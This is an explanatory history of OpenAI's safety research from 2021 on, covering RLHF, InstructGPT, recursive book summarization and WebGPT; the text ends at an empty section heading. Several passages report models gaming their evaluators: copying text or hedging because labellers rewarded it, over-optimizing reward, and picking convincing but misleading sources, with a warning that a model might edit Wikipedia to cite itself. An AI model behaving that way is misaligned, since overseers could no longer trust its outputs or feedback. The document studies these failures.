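# Safety research by OpenAI's own teams, 2021 to 2024

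## OpenAI's safety teams at the start of 2021

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Between 2021 and 2024 its employees published research on AI safety. They trained models to follow instructions by having people compare the models' answers (InstructGPT), graded mathematical reasoning step by step, tested whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and attacked GPT-4 to find faults before its release. The company also paid outside researchers to work on related problems. Most of this work falls under alignment, which means making an AI system act as its developers and users intend.

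Defenders of the research see it as proof that safety-minded staff can achieve a great deal inside a leading AI company, since a small group at OpenAI developed the training method behind ChatGPT. Doubters reply that the method mainly improved the company's products and sped up the AI race, that someone else would have developed it anyway, and that the people who led the work later left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024).

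### How human feedback trains a language model

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given everything before it. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by predicting text in a very large collection of documents. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in May 2020, was the most powerful language model at the time. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), who presented InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called the pretraining objective "misaligned" because predicting the next word of a web page is a different task from helping someone.

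Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, can narrow the gap. In its simplest form, people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) explains that the training objective for imitation does not distinguish between an invented fact and a harmless choice of synonym, and that it pushes the model to copy poor examples along with good ones.

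Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces imitation with judgment. People look at two or more outputs and pick the best. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each output a score that predicts those choices. In the usual version the scores relate to choices by a formula close to the one behind chess ratings:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

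Here r is the score. If the scores are equal, there is a 50% chance that a person prefers A, and if A's score is one point higher, the chance is about 73%. Once the reward model predicts people's choices reasonably well, the developers train the language model by trial and error to produce outputs that score highly. The reward model can score millions of answers in a day, far more than a person can judge.

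The reward model is only an approximation, so a model that chases its score without restraint will find outputs that score well and read badly. OpenAI's researchers therefore subtracted a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y for prompt x, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows as the model drifts further from the starting model. When researchers left the penalty out of an experiment on cheerful writing, the model produced strings such as "easily easily easily".

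### RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020

Before the method was used on language, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied it to simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint project of OpenAI and Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. After 900 choices, which took less than an hour, a one-legged simulated robot could do repeated backflips, a behaviour for which nobody knew how to write a scoring formula. On standard robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked almost as well as training on the true score. The paper also reported that when the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and rallied endlessly.

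Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The method needed little data to change the model's style. After 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time when the goal was cheerful prose and 86% when it was vivid description.

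Summarization went less well. With 60,000 labels, the models became what the researchers called "smart copiers", copying whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers still strongly preferred these summaries to human-written ones, which Ziegler and colleagues saw as a bad sign. They thought labellers in a hurry had probably rewarded copying because it is easy to check and usually accurate, so the models had learned what the labellers checked instead of what the researchers wanted. In another case, a model learned the opposite of what the researchers wanted because a coding error reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty. While they slept, it learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text, which labellers had been told to rate lowest.

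Stiennon and colleagues tried to fix problems with the labelling. They gathered comparisons in large batches, answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room and tracked how often labellers agreed with researchers. Agreement reached 77%, about as high as the researchers' agreement with one another. They used 64,832 comparisons and models in the style of GPT-3. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned by imitation. Some of the advantage came from the RLHF models writing longer summaries, but the best model still won about 65% of comparisons after the researchers corrected for length.

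For the same paper, the researchers optimized a series of models more and more strongly for the reward model's score. Summaries improved at first and then got worse, until higher scores went with lower human preference. Training the largest model took the equivalent of about 320 days on a single graphics processor, and the method also required thousands of hours of labellers' time.

By the end of 2020, OpenAI had a working method, a fair idea of what the method required, and a measured example of its main weakness. It had applied the method to language only in a few narrow tasks.

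### Where safety work meets capabilities research

Capabilities research aims to make AI systems more able rather than safer. RLHF never belonged clearly to either capabilities or safety research, and its developers said so. Ziegler and colleagues called the work important "both from a capability and safety perspective". Stiennon and colleagues mainly wanted to align algorithms with their designers' preferences, both in everyday applications and in later, more powerful systems. They were partly motivated by long-term safety, because the mistakes of more powerful systems would probably be more dangerous than a false summary and harder to spot. But their main result, a small model outperforming one ten times its size, also had commercial value, because smaller models cost less to run.

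An alignment tax is the performance that a model loses, or the extra cost that its developer bears, because of the effort to align it. Ouyang and colleagues found one when RLHF made their models worse at certain public tests of reading comprehension and translation. A heavy tax discourages adoption. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the AI risk research podcast AXRP, Leike said that a chatbot that is more aligned but seems much less capable would struggle against its competitors. A method that customers like better carries little or no tax in this commercial sense, so it is easy to get into a product, but critics classify it as capabilities research for the same reason.

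It is also hard to tell alignment research from capabilities research by the daily work. Leike divided alignment research into two kinds of task, and one of them, writing and running machine-learning experiments, looks much like the work of anyone trying to make models more capable. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early research on RLHF, defended his work from 2017 to 2020 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), but he also warned against assuming that progress in RLHF is automatically progress in alignment.

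### Who left, who stayed and who arrived

On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. Amodei had helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3 and had set the company's research direction with Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. He and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a project that would focus less on products and more on research. That project became Anthropic.

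Contributors to *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, an online discussion that began that winter, listed more departures, including Jack Clark, who directed policy; Chris Olah, who led research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model); Tom Brown; Sam McCandlish; Daniela Amodei; and Amanda Askell. Most of OpenAI's interpretability research stopped after Olah's group broke up. On the reasons for the departures, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16* (2026), quotes reporting from The New Yorker about a quarrel over OpenAI's charter. Dario Amodei had asked the chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect a clause under which OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious rival close to success and assist it instead. He then found that a deal had given Microsoft the power to block mergers. Altman said he did not remember the confrontation that followed.

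Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI since 2017, left separately at the end of January 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit where he at first worked alone on theory. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed him to its board.

After these departures, one contributor to the discussion wondered what alignment research was left. The headcount suggests that a good deal was. Christiano's group, then called the Reflection team and later renamed the Alignment team, had seven members when it published the summarization paper. Four of them still worked at OpenAI in the middle of 2022, and none had gone to Anthropic. Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and Ryan Lowe became primary authors on the InstructGPT paper. But the headcount doesn't account for seniority. Amodei and Christiano were the only two people who had co-written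 all three of the RLHF papers from 2017, 2019 and 2020, and both had left by February.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and a specialist in reinforcement learning, stayed. He had led the development of PPO, the training algorithm that both language papers used, and he too became an author of the InstructGPT paper. Leike, the new head of alignment, came from DeepMind, where he had spent four years working on RLHF and ways to extend it. He had also been Christiano's co-author in 2017. When he joined OpenAI in early 2021, he praised its existing work on "aligning #gpt3 using human preferences" and said he looked forward to building on it, according to VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's superalignment team dead in the water after two key departures* (2024).

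OpenAI divided its safety work among alignment researchers, a policy research group that studied the effects of AI on society and advised the company's leaders, and product safety staff who dealt with misuse of the models that customers were already using. By mid-2022 it had roughly 30 researchers on alignment and 15 on policy, compared with about 100 on capabilities. The alignment figure depends on which projects count as safety work, as described above. A sceptic who regarded InstructGPT as a capabilities project guessed that the equivalent of about ten people worked on safety full-time.

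OpenAI set up two more teams in 2023. The Superalignment team, under Leike and Sutskever, worked from July 2023 to May 2024 on aligning AI much smarter than people. Leike told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2023 that fixing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and monitoring for abuse would stay with the people responsible for ChatGPT. The Preparedness team, formed late that year, tracked catastrophic risks from OpenAI's most advanced models. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI created a separate team in September 2024 to promote its mission, then disbanded it in early 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere.

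### Three questions for each piece of work

A person or team's counterfactual influence is the difference they made compared with what would have happened without them. It can matter for a year or two even if someone else would eventually have done the same work. For RLHF, there is some evidence of independent effort. Ziegler and colleagues noted that another group, Böhm and colleagues, had trained a summarization model on human evaluations at about the same time. A comment under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argues that Schulman would have built ChatGPT with RLHF or something equally good, whatever the earlier safety researchers had done. Neither point shows when a substitute would have arrived, or whether its makers would have studied its failures as carefully.

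Author lists partly show who directed the research and who carried it out, which bears on how much OpenAI lost when its leaders left. Stiennon and colleagues randomised the order of four of their main authors, so the order of those names doesn't indicate seniority, but they named Christiano as team lead. In the InstructGPT paper of 2022, Ouyang and colleagues named Leike and Lowe as leads and marked Askell and Christiano as having contributed before leaving OpenAI. The paper therefore rests partly on work by staff who had left a year earlier.

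OpenAI's use of RLHF in a product is documented. Leike told 80,000 Hours that people's choices between sample answers become a training signal for ChatGPT. Other cases are harder to establish, because a company can publish a method and later release a model that behaves as if it had used that method, without confirming the link. OpenAI's 2026 job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Science* describes in general terms a team that publishes research and puts promising techniques into deployed models, but confirming that a particular technique was used requires a system card, a technical report or the word of someone who was there.

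## InstructGPT, 2021 to early 2022

OpenAI's only commercial product at this time was an application programming interface (API) that let paying customers send text to GPT-3 and receive a continuation. Customers found GPT-3 hard to steer. Jan Leike gave Fortune's Jeremy Kahn the example of asking it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might well respond with similar requests, such as one to explain the big bang to a six-year-old, according to Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*. It was predicting how a web page containing that line would continue. InstructGPT answered the question, with a reply, printed in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), that began "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

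InstructGPT is OpenAI's name for versions of GPT-3 that it fine-tuned to follow instructions. Like the earlier summarization work, the research combined imitation of human-written answers with RLHF, but it covered whatever tasks customers requested instead of only summarization.

### Prompts and labellers

The researchers needed instructions to train a model on, but GPT-3's customers rarely wrote plain ones, so contractors wrote the first batch of prompts. Some were tasks the contractors made up, some paired an instruction with several worked examples, and some imitated uses that people had described in their applications for API access. OpenAI trained a first model on contractors' answers to these prompts and released it in beta in January 2021.

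Customers then supplied real instructions by trying this model in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with the API. OpenAI notified them that it might use their prompts for training. The researchers removed personal information from the training prompts, used at most about 200 prompts per customer, and tested their models only on prompts from customers whose data they had not trained on.

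Customers asked most often for open-ended text generation, which made up 46% of the prompts that the researchers used for ranking. General questions made up 12% and brainstorming 11%. Classification and questions about a supplied text, which are common in academic tests, together made up about 6%. At least 96% of the data was in English.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. It screened candidates with a test because some prompts touched on sensitive subjects. Candidates flagged offensive or upsetting text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate requests. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and looked for agreement of roughly 75%. The hired labellers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons.

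### The three training steps

**Demonstrations.** Contractors wrote the answers they thought the model should give to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Contractors also wrote about 11,300 of the prompts, and customers supplied the other 1,430. The prompts were less varied than the total suggests, because contractors often wrote one general instruction with several examples, which the researchers turned into several training items.

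The training went through this data 16 times. After the first pass, the model became worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, which is normally a signal to stop training. But Ouyang and colleagues found that people's ratings of its answers kept improving, so they chose the final version by its reward-model score.

**Rankings.** The second dataset had about 33,000 prompts, four-fifths of them from customers. For each prompt, a labeller saw four to nine answers from different models. The labeller rated each answer from 1 to 7 for overall quality, noted faults such as invented facts or harmful advice, and then ranked the answers from best to worst. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36.

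A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from these pairs. Its training minimised this loss:

loss = −[1 / (K(K−1)/2)] × E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the labeller preferred, y_l is the other answer, and r is the reward model's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), another form of the chess-style formula from the previous section, turns the gap between two scores into a probability. E is the average over the comparison data. The fraction in front divides by the number of pairs of answers for each prompt, so that a prompt with nine answers does not count six times as much as a prompt with four.

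Suppose the preferred answer scores 1.2 and the other scores 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the reward model gives the labeller's choice a 69% chance. The loss is −log(0.69), or 0.37. If the labeller had chosen the other answer, that choice would have had only a 31% chance, and the loss would have been 1.17. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average loss, mostly by correcting confident mistakes.

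Comparisons from one ranking overlap heavily because each answer appears in several of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt at once, which also saved computation because the model scored each answer only once. They also tried reward models with 175 billion parameters, but found that training them was unstable and took much more computation.

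**Reinforcement learning.** The last dataset had about 31,000 customer prompts and no human labels. The researchers started from a GPT-3 model that they had fine-tuned briefly on the demonstrations. In each round the model answered a prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and PPO adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A full run used 256,000 answers, or about eight for each prompt.

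The complete objective, which training tried to make as large as possible, was:

objective = E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ E[log π(z)]

The first average runs over customer prompts x and the answers y that the model wrote for them. It contains the reward r and the drift penalty described earlier, which compares the model in training (π) with the model it started as (π₀). The researchers set β, the strength of the penalty, to 0.02, so an answer that had become ten times as probable lost about 0.05 points of reward. This probability ratio is multiplied across the words of an answer, so a long answer that the starting model would hardly ever have written could lose far more. Labellers gave poor ratings to models trained with β at 2 and to those trained with β at 0, which removed the penalty and left the model free to over-optimize the reward.

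The second average, which was new, runs over passages z from GPT-3's original pretraining data and rewards the model for still predicting them well. The researchers added this pretraining term to reduce the alignment tax, and they called the models trained with it InstructGPT. Its weight γ was 27.8. With γ at zero, the formula describes ordinary RLHF.

### What labellers preferred

The researchers trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters and tested them on prompts from new customers. They measured how often labellers preferred each model's answers to those of a baseline, the 175-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations. The smallest InstructGPT model scored higher than the full-size GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters.

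Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, with a margin of error of 3 points. GPT-3 is at a disadvantage when it receives a bare instruction, so the researchers also tested it with an introductory text containing examples, meant to get it to follow instructions. Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida, two of the authors, each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3 in a contest to write this text, and the researchers used Almeida's because it earned the highest reward-model score. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time when GPT-3 had this help.

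These comparisons could have favoured InstructGPT for two other reasons. The test prompts came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, so the researchers repeated the test with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results changed little. Most of the judges were also contractors whose preferences had shaped the model. A second group, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The researchers also trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of the labellers and tested how well they predicted the choices of the remaining fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for labellers whose choices were in the training data. The model had therefore learned more than the habits of a few individuals, although both groups of contractors came from the same two hiring channels.

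Each stage of training improved the results. GPT-3 alone did worst, GPT-3 with the introductory text did better, the model trained on demonstrations did better still, and the RLHF models did best. Labellers also found that InstructGPT obeyed explicit limits more often than GPT-3, such as a request to answer in two paragraphs or less.

Other groups were already training models to follow instructions by adding written instructions to public datasets for tasks such as classification and question answering. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the full-size GPT-3 on two collections of this kind, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The test favoured InstructGPT, whose training prompts came from the same source as the test prompts. But customers were paying to run prompts like these,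 and the public datasets contained little open-ended writing.

InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in areas where it had received almost no feedback. It could answer questions about computer code, and it wrote a story in French about a frog that travels to ancient Greece. When asked for the same story in Swedish, it wrote mostly in English. The researchers picked these prompts by hand and did not measure the behaviour systematically, so the examples show that InstructGPT could generalize this way, but not how reliably.

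### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

Some customer tasks, such as summarizing an article, call for an answer that uses only the text supplied. On these tasks GPT-3 made up information 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21% of the time. A chart in OpenAI's announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, also gives 41% for GPT-3, but gives 17% for InstructGPT and 8% for a model trained on demonstrations alone. On the chart's figures, the improvement came from training on demonstrations, and reinforcement learning reversed part of it. Labellers still preferred InstructGPT's answers overall.

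The researchers also used TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. An automatic grader rated 69% of the largest InstructGPT model's answers both true and informative, compared with 25% for GPT-3. Two of the test's creators, Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, pointed out that the automatic grading exaggerated the gains. Human graders found improvements that the researchers called small but significant, and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. In the first version of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. They changed this to "more often" in the version for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference later that year.

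To measure toxicity, the researchers gave the models the beginnings of sentences, many of them offensive, and scored the continuations with Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector. Human labellers also rated a sample. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a polite and respectful continuation, but it was no better without that request. When the prompt asked for "maximally biased and offensive language", the largest InstructGPT model had an average toxicity score of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3. InstructGPT followed instructions better, which made it less or more toxic depending on the request.

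InstructGPT showed no improvement over GPT-3 on bias. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she". A model with no preference gives both sentences equal probability, which is an entropy of 1 bit, and lower entropy means a stronger preference. On 120 such pairs about gender and occupation, GPT-3 scored 0.735 and InstructGPT 0.737. When the prompt asked for respectful language, GPT-3's entropy rose to 0.80 and InstructGPT's fell to 0.70, which counts as more bias. The measure is crude, however, because the researchers noticed that instructions seemed to make InstructGPT more certain of its choices whether or not they matched a stereotype, which would lower its entropy either way.

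### The alignment tax and the cost of training

Ordinary RLHF lowered the models' scores on several standard tests. The table shows scores out of 100 for the 175-billion-parameter models, each with a few worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF without pretraining data | RLHF with pretraining data (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
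| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (common-sense completion) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Without the pretraining term, nothing in the objective directly rewarded the model for keeping skills that customers' prompts seldom used. The researchers tested whether strengthening the drift penalty, which holds the model near its starting point, would be enough to preserve those skills. On the smallest model, they raised β to 2, 100 times the usual value, but the reward fell sharply and the lost skills did not fully return. Mixing in pretraining data worked better because it trained the model directly on general text prediction. For every answer the model wrote during reinforcement learning, the researchers had it predict eight passages of pretraining text. This doubled the training time and hardly changed labellers'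 preferences.

Adding pretraining data only partly reversed the losses. Without worked examples in the prompt, the score on DROP fell from 27.5 for GPT-3 to 13.1 after ordinary RLHF, and rose only to 15.2 with the pretraining data. The model trained on demonstrations alone scored 15.8, so much of the loss on this test seems to come from fine-tuning in general rather than reinforcement learning in particular. Ouyang and colleagues also warned that the pretraining data contains undesirable text, and that training on it again could bring back some of the behaviour they were trying to remove.

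Training InstructGPT took little compute compared with pretraining GPT-3. Pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a quadrillion operations per second for a day. Fine-tuning the largest model on demonstrations took 4.9, and the largest InstructGPT run took 60, or about 1.6% of the pretraining compute. The procedure also required human labour, which OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022), by Leike, John Schulman and Jeff Wu, put at about 20,000 hours of feedback, roughly ten years of full-time work for one person.

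Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, more spending on alignment was a better investment than a larger model. A company could accept this argument on commercial grounds alone, and it made the result attractive to people with no interest in safety. An early outside reaction, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, recommended the paper to "even purely capabilities focused folks" because a model 100 times smaller had performed so well. In its announcement, OpenAI suggested that the training mainly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that customers had struggled to bring out with clever prompts. After ChatGPT, people argued for a long time about whether unlocking these abilities had sped up AI development.

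### Obedience, and whose preferences counted

During training, labellers prioritised helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, the researchers told labellers that truthfulness and harmlessness were usually more important, because these were what the researchers really cared about.

As a result, InstructGPT in most cases did what the user asked even when this could cause harm, which the researchers described as perhaps the models' greatest limitation. They gave an example in which someone asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 only produced more questions, including "How can I get away with murder?" InstructGPT gave a paragraph of advice that included switching bar codes and bribing an employee. Leike also told Kahn that the model followed instructions so well that someone could easily make it more racist or sexist.

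The team considered training the model to refuse some requests but left this for later work. One difficulty was that harm depends on context. A toxic sentence does damage in a customer-service chat, but a developer may need thousands of them to train a toxicity filter. Another was that a model trained to refuse some requests may start refusing innocent ones. Meanwhile, OpenAI relied on reviewing customers' applications before they went live, offering content filters and monitoring for misuse.

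InstructGPT also made simpler mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and listed theories. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that they had caused the second mistake by telling labellers to reward humility about uncertain matters. The labellers may have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model would then have learned to score hedging highly. Something similar happened in 2019, when labellers rewarded copying and the models learned to copy.

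Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned the model with the preferences of a particular group, not with human values, and they described who was in that group. Of the 19 labellers who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and none was 65 or older. Usually only one labeller judged each comparison, so the data mostly could not show where labellers disagreed. The 73% agreement rate suggests that they often did. Nearly all the respondents thought the pay was fair, though the researchers did not disclose the amount.

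The researchers' own views shaped the results alongside the labellers', because the researchers wrote the instructions and settled the hard cases. Customers also had influence because they chose the prompts, and their interests can differ from those of the people who use their products. For example, a company may want a model that keeps users on its site for as long as possible, which the users may not want. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees and so leaned towards people they knew. Ouyang and colleagues thought better sampling could not fully solve the problem, because no single model can match everyone's preferences at once. They suggested models that different groups could adjust to their own values, but noted that someone would still have to decide which groups to include.

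### Release on the API

On 27 January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API, though customers could still choose GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described the change as the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product. About half of the API's traffic was going through InstructGPT before the change, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic*. Sutskever concluded that more aligned models do better in the market.

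The models on the API differed slightly from those in the paper. In a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI said it had trained the deployed models on the same human feedback with a "similar but slightly different" method, which it promised to describe later. Most readers missed the footnote, and for months outside researchers attributed the quirks of these models to RLHF, until one of them published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, on the forum LessWrong.

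OpenAI then released an index of its models that named the method FeedME, short for "feedback made easy". *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) describes FeedME as supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI trained the API model text-davinci-001 and its successor, text-davinci-002, this way. For text-davinci-003, it switched to PPO and a reward model trained on comparisons, as in the InstructGPT paper.

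OpenAI's claim to have put alignment research into its product is true of the human feedback and less clearly true of reinforcement learning. The labellers, their instructions and their ratings all came from the alignment project, and those ratings shaped the models customers received. But the new default model was not directly trained with reinforcement learning, the step that distinguishes RLHF from imitation. Reinforcement learning may have contributed indirectly: when someone asked Leike which models had written the top-rated outputs, he replied that they were a mix of previously trained ones, which could have included RLHF models. Yet in August 2022 OpenAI was still calling RLHF its main technique for aligning its deployed language models.

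By then OpenAI had also learned from customers that, although they preferred InstructGPT on average, some found its writing much less creative than that of the original models. The company had not noticed this on public benchmarks. It described the then-current versions as "quite far from fully aligned" because they sometimes failed to follow simple instructions and did not reliably refuse harmful tasks.

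### Credits and parallel work

The paper lists 20 authors, nine of them as primary authors, and describes the work as a joint project of the Alignment team, which Lowe and Leike led. Christiano is one of the nine, although he had already left OpenAI, as had Amanda Askell, who was by then at Anthropic. The first InstructGPT model went into beta in January 2021, the month Christiano left and about when Leike arrived, so contractors must have begun writing demonstrations before the leadership changed. The later stages, including most of the work on customers' prompts, took place under Lowe and Leike, but they used a method Christiano had helped design and worked with colleagues he had led.

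Anthropic was working on the same problem. The conference version of the InstructGPT paper cited two papers by groups that included Askell as concurrent work on language assistants and RLHF. The second, *Training a helpful and harmless assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback*, appeared in April 2022, less than three months after InstructGPT became the default. A general-purpose assistant trained with RLHF would therefore probably have existed in 2022 without OpenAI's team. Anthropic's work is weaker evidence that the idea would have spread without OpenAI's safety researchers, because Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI and two of them, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, had co-written the original 2017 paper.

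## Research on judging answers that people cannot easily check, 2021 to 2022

How well RLHF works depends on how well people can judge the outputs. A labeller who has not read a novel cannot tell whether a summary of it is accurate, and few people could find every flaw in a large program. In such cases, RLHF rewards whatever looks right to the judge. OpenAI warned in August 2022 that its models might learn to tell evaluators what they wanted to hear instead of the truth.

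Scalable oversight refers to methods, often using AI assistance, for judging AI outputs that people cannot easily check alone. By 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had proposed three such methods. In iterated amplification, people split a hard task into easier ones, give those to AI systems and train a new system on the combined results. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike proposed with colleagues at DeepMind, people train AI assistants on simple tasks and then use them to help judge harder ones. Early experiments mostly used toy problems or had people stand in for the AI debaters. In 2021 and 2022, OpenAI's teams tried related ideas on realistic tasks with large language models.

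### Summarizing books in pieces

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used GPT-3 to summarize books that averaged more than 100,000 words. The model could read only 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) at a time, so the researchers cut each book into short passages. The model summarized each passage, then groups of those summaries, until a single summary covered the whole book. Each step shortened the text by a factor of five to ten. The researchers also showed the model summaries of earlier parts to help it follow the story.

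Labellers checked each summary only against the text that the model had just read, which was either one passage or a set of lower-level summaries. Feedback on whole-book summaries would have cost more than 50 times as much per item, because someone would have had to read the book first. The training followed the same steps as OpenAI's earlier summarization work. On summaries of single passages, a model trained on 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons clearly outperformed one trained on 20,000 demonstrations, and labellers made comparisons three times as fast as they wrote demonstrations.

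For the final test, the researchers took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the review site Goodreads, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. They gave a 6 to just over 5% of the best model's summaries and a 5 to just over 15%. On average, that model's summaries were much worse than the human ones and often read like lists of events.

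Splitting books into passages caused some mistakes. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. A labeller checking the summary against the same passage could easily have approved it. Errors also built up from level to level, so labellers rated whole-book summaries lower than the output of any single step. Models trained only on the opening section of each book did about as well as those trained on all levels.

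Leike and Paul Christiano managed the project, although Christiano had left OpenAI by the time the paper appeared. Newer language models can read a whole novel at once, so they don't need it split into sections. Splitting can still help a person check a summary, because they can trace a doubtful claim through the lower-level summaries to the original text.

### Answers with sources

Checking whether a quoted source supports a claim is easier than checking whether the claim is true. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used this in *WebGPT* to get better feedback on factual answers. They gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser to search with Bing, follow links, scroll and copy quotations. The model then wrote an answer based on the quotations it had collected, and labellers judged the answer with those quotations beside it.

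Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. Their best system wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one the reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-n sampling, without using reinforcement learning. Labellers preferred its answers to those of the model trained on demonstrations alone 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers thought best-of-64 might have done better partly because it could visit many more websites and choose among the results afterwards.

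Labellers preferred WebGPT's best-of-64 answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For the Reddit comparison, the researchers removed the citations and hired new judges. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, 75% of the answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. These scores were better than GPT-3's but worse than people's. WebGPT sometimes relied on poor sources. For example, when asked whether a person who dreams of something and makes a wish will succeed, it answered that the power of thought can make wishes come true.

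Nakano and colleagues saw that their method also rewarded a model for picking whichever sources labellers would find convincing, even if those sources misrepresented the evidence. WebGPT already tended to accept the assumptions in a question, and its citations made its mistakes look more authoritative. The researchers suggested debate as a remedy, with models searching for evidence on both sides. They also warned that a model able to fill in forms on the live web might edit Wikipedia to create a source for its own answer, and that reinforcement learning would probably reward this if it happened by chance. They judged the risk from WebGPT's web access very low, because it could only search and follow links, but argued that developers of more capable models should have to meet a higher burden of proof.

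WebGPT's four project leaders, including John Schulman, were at OpenAI, but they credited people who had already left with some of the ideas. Christiano and Beth Barnes had suggested the project, and Dario Amodei had suggested work on factual errors. ChatGPT can now search the web and link to its sources much as WebGPT did, though this does not show that OpenAI reused WebGPT's training method.

### Critiques written by the model

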